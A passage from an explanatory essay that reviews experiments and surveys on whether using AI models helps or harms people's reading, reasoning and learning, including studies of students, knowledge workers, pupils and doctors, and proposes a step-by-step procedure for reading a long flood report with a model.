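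Trying the task first did not fully protect students from the model's influence. About 39% of the students who did this made at least one change for the worse after seeing GPT-4's hint. One student deleted a correct suggestion, possibly because GPT-4 had not included it.

### Training people to reason

People can also prepare by learning how to reason before they get a model. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. The students wrote about 180 words advising the university's shop on how to get more alumni to notice and buy its merchandise.

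Beforehand, some classes played a causal reasoning game that taught them to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each step should happen and state when it would not. The other classes answered the same questions without teaching or feedback. Some classes of each kind could then use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for the advice. Twenty master's students scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each came from. The researchers used language models to measure the reasoning and ideas in the texts.

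The table shows how far each group differed from students who had neither the training nor ChatGPT, in standard deviations of each measure.

| Measure | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the raters | −0.13 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Number of ideas | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Coherent logic | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| Explaining why an idea should work | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
| Stating when it would fail | 0.85 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
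| Difference from other students' ideas | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.47 |

Combining training with ChatGPT improved the three measures of reasoning by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the raters' score, the combination did no better than ChatGPT alone. The preregistration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), listed a combined effect larger than the sum as its first hypothesis and the raters' score as a primary outcome.

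The scoring guide helps explain this. It gave points for naming many ways to reach former students and make buying easier, which a model can list in seconds. It gave none for saying when the plan would fail, though for an adviser judging the flood basin, that could be the most important sentence in the report.

OpenAI was a partner in the study, and four of the twelve authors worked for the company during the project, as employees or a contractor. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) calls the effects "complementary", which is fair because each treatment improved different things. But the researchers assigned only 13 whole classes, so small effects could reflect differences between classes, though ChatGPT's effect on scores is probably too large to be explained that way. Students also wrote their advice straight after the game, with a reminder to use what they had learned, so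 the study doesn't show that they would still use it a month later.

More importantly, nobody tested the students afterwards without ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students learned anything or just got better text, and OpenAI adds that a polished answer reveals less about what a student understands.

In the Middlebury experiment, graders rated essays by students with access to AI 0.34 standard deviations higher than those of the comparison group, according to Contractor and Reyes. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the gap was 0.24. Students who had used AI to do the work for them also got higher ratings at first, but that advantage was gone a week later. Only a handful of students did this, but their results illustrate how someone can hand in better work without having learned more.

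### A procedure for one long report

These results support reading and drafting before asking the model, if there is enough time. The table applies this to the 100-page flood report, assuming that 25 pages are relevant to the decision and that the adviser reads 250 words a minute.

| Step | Minutes | Tested or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the council needs to know, such as which storms the basin can handle | 5 | Inference |
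| 2. Use the table of contents to find the relevant pages and read them without the model | 40 | Tested with seven documents. Selecting pages from a long report is inference |
| 3. Write a provisional recommendation with reasons | 10 | Tested as part of working alone first |
| 4. Give the model the full report and the draft, and ask for missing points, opposing arguments and page numbers | 10 | Tested for late access in general. This particular request is inference |
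| 5. Check those pages and revise the draft | 15 | Revising is tested. Checking the pages first is inference |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, or tested any of its steps on a 100-page report. The draft in step 3 gives the adviser something to compare with the model's answer. It also resembles note-taking, which worked better than a chatbot for the English pupils. Step 4 gives the adviser a second chance to find the basin's two-hour limit if it was on one of the 75 skipped pages. Step 5 is included because Singh's students sometimes replaced good work with worse work.

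The extra effort may not always help, as in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*. Step 1 may add little if the adviser already knows the subject well.

### When to skip it

The procedure takes 80 minutes, which is half as long as reading the whole report but far longer than reading a one-page summary. An adviser who only wants the price of the basin should ask the model for it and check the page.

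An adviser with 15 minutes should also start with the model. In Zhi's experiment, people who had to hurry and got the model late wrote the weakest essays, and 38% of them barely used or avoided it. The adviser could ask the model where the report discusses the basin's limits and spend most of the 15 minutes reading those pages.

The adviser has eight reports to cover and needs summaries to decide which one deserves the 80 minutes. But *First Impressions* suggests that a summary has more influence when people read it first. The adviser might reduce that influence by closing the summary and writing the provisional recommendation from the report's own pages, though this is also an inference.

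For other reports, the decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose reading a summary and asking a few questions takes 5 minutes, so the procedure costs an extra 75. If it prevents a serious misreading in one report out of 20, the adviser spends

75 / 0.05 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours,

for each misreading prevented. That is too much for a routine report whose errors someone can correct with an email. It is cheap for a £6 million basin that might not keep the shops dry.

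## Does regular use weaken the ability to read and reason unaided?

Suppose the adviser has worked from AI summaries for a year. In a meeting, they are handed a ten-page report on bus routes and have to give a councillor their opinion without using AI. The year of summaries may have harmed the adviser in two ways. They may know less about the flood basin and the other subjects they covered that year, because they read only summaries. They may also have become a worse reader, who gets less from the bus report than they would have a year earlier.

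Most comprehension experiments give people a text and then ask about that text, so they test only whether AI affects how well people understand what they read with it. To test whether regular use weakens the ability to read and reason unaided, researchers have to ask about a text that is new to everyone, without letting anyone use AI. They also need a comparison group that read as much without AI, and enough time for a skill to change. Ideally, the test comes some days after people last used AI, so that any annoyance at losing it has passed.

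Such a study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups if

people per group ≈ 16 / d².

Detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. Keeping 400 people away from AI for six months is difficult. If half of them use it anyway, the measured difference shrinks to about 0.1, and the study needs 1,600 people per group.

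### Ten minutes with a model

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading. In each, they randomly chose who could use GPT-5 for a series of problems, then took it away and compared the groups on three final problems. This is the right kind of test for whether AI use weakens unaided ability, but the exposure was very short, since a session lasted about 15 minutes.

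In the reading experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts that disagreed, for instance on whether video game tournaments are a sport. Each question asked how the second text's author would respond to the first text and offered four answers. These questions test comprehension and, to a lesser extent, critical judgement.

Everyone first answered one question without help. One group then answered five questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the texts and the answer options, so participants could just ask it for the answer. The other group had a sidebar with general tips for answering reading questions. Both sidebars disappeared for the last three questions. Liu and colleagues excluded 33 people who had failed an attention check or got the first question wrong.

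| Experiment | People analysed | Right answers: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it | d for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

People who had lost access to the AI model did worse in all three experiments. In the reading experiment, they averaged 0.4 fewer correct answers out of three. The plausible range for the standardised effect size (d) is 0.11 to 0.73, so the true effect could be slight or fairly large.

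The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve that many without knowing any arithmetic, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the effect was less than half as large. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, the researchers also excluded people based on unaided performance, but on only a single question.

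### Lost skill, missed practice or less effort

Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to read, and Liu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. At least three other explanations could account for the drop.

People given GPT-5 may have missed some practice. The questions in the reading experiment all have the same form, so answering five alone is good training for the last three. In both fractions experiments, one of the final problems was identical to an earlier one, which the comparison group had to work out unaided. In the second, that group did as well on the final problems as on the pretest, even though most of the final problems were harder, which suggests that the group had improved. The AI group may simply have improved less. Liu and colleagues themselves argue that, at minimum, AI takes away opportunities to practise.

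Some participants also stopped trying. Skipping cost them nothing, because their pay didn't depend on right answers. If every skipped reading question counts as wrong, the share of right answers among the questions people did attempt is

- had AI: 76 / 92 ≈ 83%
- never had it: 89 / 99 ≈ 90%

Roughly half of the 13-point gap comes from people giving up. The rest could be larger than it looks if those who gave up would have struggled most. Paying people for each right answer would help show how much of the drop came from reduced effort.

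The third possibility is that losing the AI disrupted people's work. Both groups lost a sidebar, so the change on screen was similar, but losing a page of tips is very different from losing a tool that answers the question. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels slow. This feeling might pass within the hour, or it might grow with every use, as they fear. The experiments can't show which, because they tested people immediately after removing the AI.

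The type of use may also matter, but Liu and colleagues report results by type of use only for the second fractions experiment. The 61% of AI users who mainly wanted answers got 65% of the final problems right and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76% right and skipped 5%, similar to the comparison group.

The gap between people who asked GPT-5 for answers and people who asked it for hints may partly be due to differences between the people themselves, so it doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless. The 37 people who had access to GPT-5 but said they hadn't used it got 89% right, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group. Both groups had worked alone, so the most likely reason is that more able or more motivated people were less inclined to use the model. It remains unknown whether asking a model to explain a passage affects reading in the same way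 as asking it for the answer.

### A gain that lasted a week

The Middlebury experiment points the other way, though its two versions differ on how much students retained. In the July 2026 version, published through IZA, a network of labour economists, Contractor and Reyes reported that students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher straight after studying and 5.1 points higher a week later, when nobody had AI. Both gains were statistically significant. In the October revision, the gain after a week is 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

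The test covered the topic that students had studied the week before, so it is evidence about the first claim. The essays are slightly more relevant to the second, because in the second session students answered a new question about the same topic without AI. In the July version, graders found the essays of students who had used AI the week before clearer (0.30 standard deviations) and more relevant (0.26), while the difference in overall quality could have been chance. One session with AI evidently did not make these students worse at writing unaided, but a single session, whether it lasts ten minutes or 35, cannot show the effects of regular use.

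The results may differ from Liu's because the tasks were different. Liu's participants had nothing left to do once GPT-5 had answered a reading question, while the Middlebury students still had to write an essay. Those with AI spent about 10% more time reading and searching and 12% less time writing. They also used nearly all of the time available, perhaps because a computer lab offers few distractions. Contractor and Reyes warn that students at home often use AI to finish sooner, and that the Middlebury results therefore don't imply that wider use will raise learning overall.

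Both versions also report that students who used AI to explain things kept more of their gains than students who had it do the work. After a week, the explainers' lead was similar in both versions (0.29 standard deviations in July, 0.24 in October), but the other group's result reversed. In July, that group was 32% of users and was still 0.19 ahead, a difference that could be chance. In the October revision, the group was only a handful of students, and they were 0.24 behind. Because the result reversed when researchers sorted the same logs again, it is weak evidence that having AI write does lasting harm.

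### What people say about their own thinking

People use AI at work for months or years, much longer than a laboratory session lasts. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks for which they had used AI. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made this easier or harder.

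People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. They also said their effort had shifted from finding information and writing to checking the output, fitting it into their work and making sure it met their standards.

The survey can't show that AI makes workers think less. Workers may be confident in AI because they rarely check its output and so find few mistakes. A third factor, such as the type of task, could also explain both answers, since AI tends to be reliable at routine jobs that need little thought anyway, such as rewording an email. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and for differences between people, such as their age, occupation and general tendency to reflect, but these adjustments can only account for factors the survey measured, and only as well as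 it measured them.

The answers are also people's own impressions. The researchers first showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking whether a piece of code works, so that everyone understood the questions. This probably made the answers more consistent, but someone who missed a gap in a report can't tell the researchers they missed it.

Even if confidence in AI caused people to think less, the survey would not show that they had become less able to think, because it covered particular tasks at one point in time. An adviser who accepts an AI's wording for a routine letter may still read the flood report as critically as ever. Researchers would need to test the same people twice to find a decline.

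### Pupils and doctors over months

The largest long-term study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at Chinese secondary schools. The pupils began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes over the same period between those who had started and those who had not.

After pupils started using AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it in 30% less time. But within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%, for example from 75 to 60. Scores fell by 24% on high school entrance exams and by 18% on college entrance exams, and the full drop appeared only after about two years.

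The losses grew with use, from about 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who seemed to have AI do their homework, judging by their very short working times and high scores. Users who spent about as long on homework as pupils who didn't use AI lost little.

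The study did not assign AI use at random. Its method removes stable differences between pupils, but a pupil who is losing interest in school may start using AI then and would have done worse anyway. This could also explain part of the relationship between hours of use and the fall. Still, a fall this large among so many pupils is hard to explain by loss of interest alone.

These results don't establish whether the pupils became worse readers. The exams covered nine subjects, and someone who copies their history homework will do badly in a history exam even if they read as well as ever. This would fit the pattern of losses, which were largest in social science and smaller in languages, where exams presumably depend more on reading itself. It would also fit the delay in losses on the entrance exams, which probably cover several years of material, so a pupil who had only just begun to copy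 homework would still know most of it. But a general loss of reading ability could also produce delayed losses, so the delay is only a hint. A much more direct test would use an unfamiliar text that required no knowledge from lessons.

A study of an American maths platform supports the same explanation. According to a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time practising text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than graph problems. In supervised tests, they then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in reasoning should have affected both. The comparison can't rule out some decline in both, but it does show a loss tied to the exercises students could most easily skip.

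Few trials randomly assign students for a whole course. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses one such trial, with 2,379 students at a large American public university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity in the online course system by 0.90. The trial's researchers suggest that the tutor drew students away from other ways of learning. Grades measure what students learned in a course, and are only weak evidence of how well they would read something new.

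For skilled adults, the closest evidence comes from medicine. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, includes a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics introduced a tool that points out possible growths, 795 from before and 648 from after. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with a loss of skill, but the patients or the clinics' routines may also have changed. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrow visual skill that doctors use many times a day, so it may decline differently from reading, which people keep practising in emails and novels.

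Studies of reading itself are much shorter. The study in which undergraduates drifted towards passive reading over several weeks had no comparison group. Fang and colleagues, however, found that students' written criticism improved after two weeks of practice with AI agents that challenged their answers. Regular AI use could therefore strengthen a reader's skills as well as weaken them, depending on what the reader has to do.

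### What reviewers and experts conclude

Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 studies that each pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, but the audit found serious flaws in them. The economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, did his own count and classed 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Of the 14 he could confirm were registered in advance, 9 were positive, nearly the same share. That makes it less likely that unwelcome results have gone unpublished, though 14 studies is a small sample.

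Such a count combines very different tools and comparisons, and mostly covers whether people learned a particular lesson. Forty-nine studies in which a tutor helped pupils with algebra would not show whether someone who reads summaries for years still reads well.

Walker and colleagues at Stanford University applied a stricter standard in their review of November 2026. They accepted only 52 papers from a collection of 1,686 as strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students. AI helped learning more often when students used it to understand material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A few studies found that gains lasted for three days to a week. They concluded that the evidence does not yet show whether AI produces long-term gains in learning.

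The review may have missed relevant work because it draws mainly on one archive of preprints and a language model did the first round of sorting. Most of the new studies of academic results concern science and computing, not reading.

*University of Minnesota report warns student AI use poses 'severe' threat* (MPR News, 2026) describes a survey of experts by psychologists at the university. The experts agreed that good research is scarce. They also broadly agreed that introducing AI in some settings could severely disrupt learning, above all in primary school. Their agreement deserves some weight because it rests on decades of research into how children learn to read and write. But it is a forecast rather than a measured effect, and experts who rely on the same theory could all be wrong in the same way.

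An adult who relies on summaries may get rusty, but a child who has a model condense every chapter may never learn to find the main point of a text. The term for this in research on medical training cited by Liu and colleagues is "never-skilling". If missed practice causes the damage, as the findings on fractions and Chinese homework suggest, children are at greater risk than advisers because they have had less practice.

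Panayiota Kendeou, a lead author of the Minnesota report, therefore thinks pupils should work on their own first and be given AI once they have the relevant skill, for instance to test an argument they have already written. Deming gives much the same advice. Adults can roughly check whether their own reading and reasoning are getting weaker by reading a ten-page report without a model every month or so, writing down its argument and weakest point, and only then asking a model what they missed.
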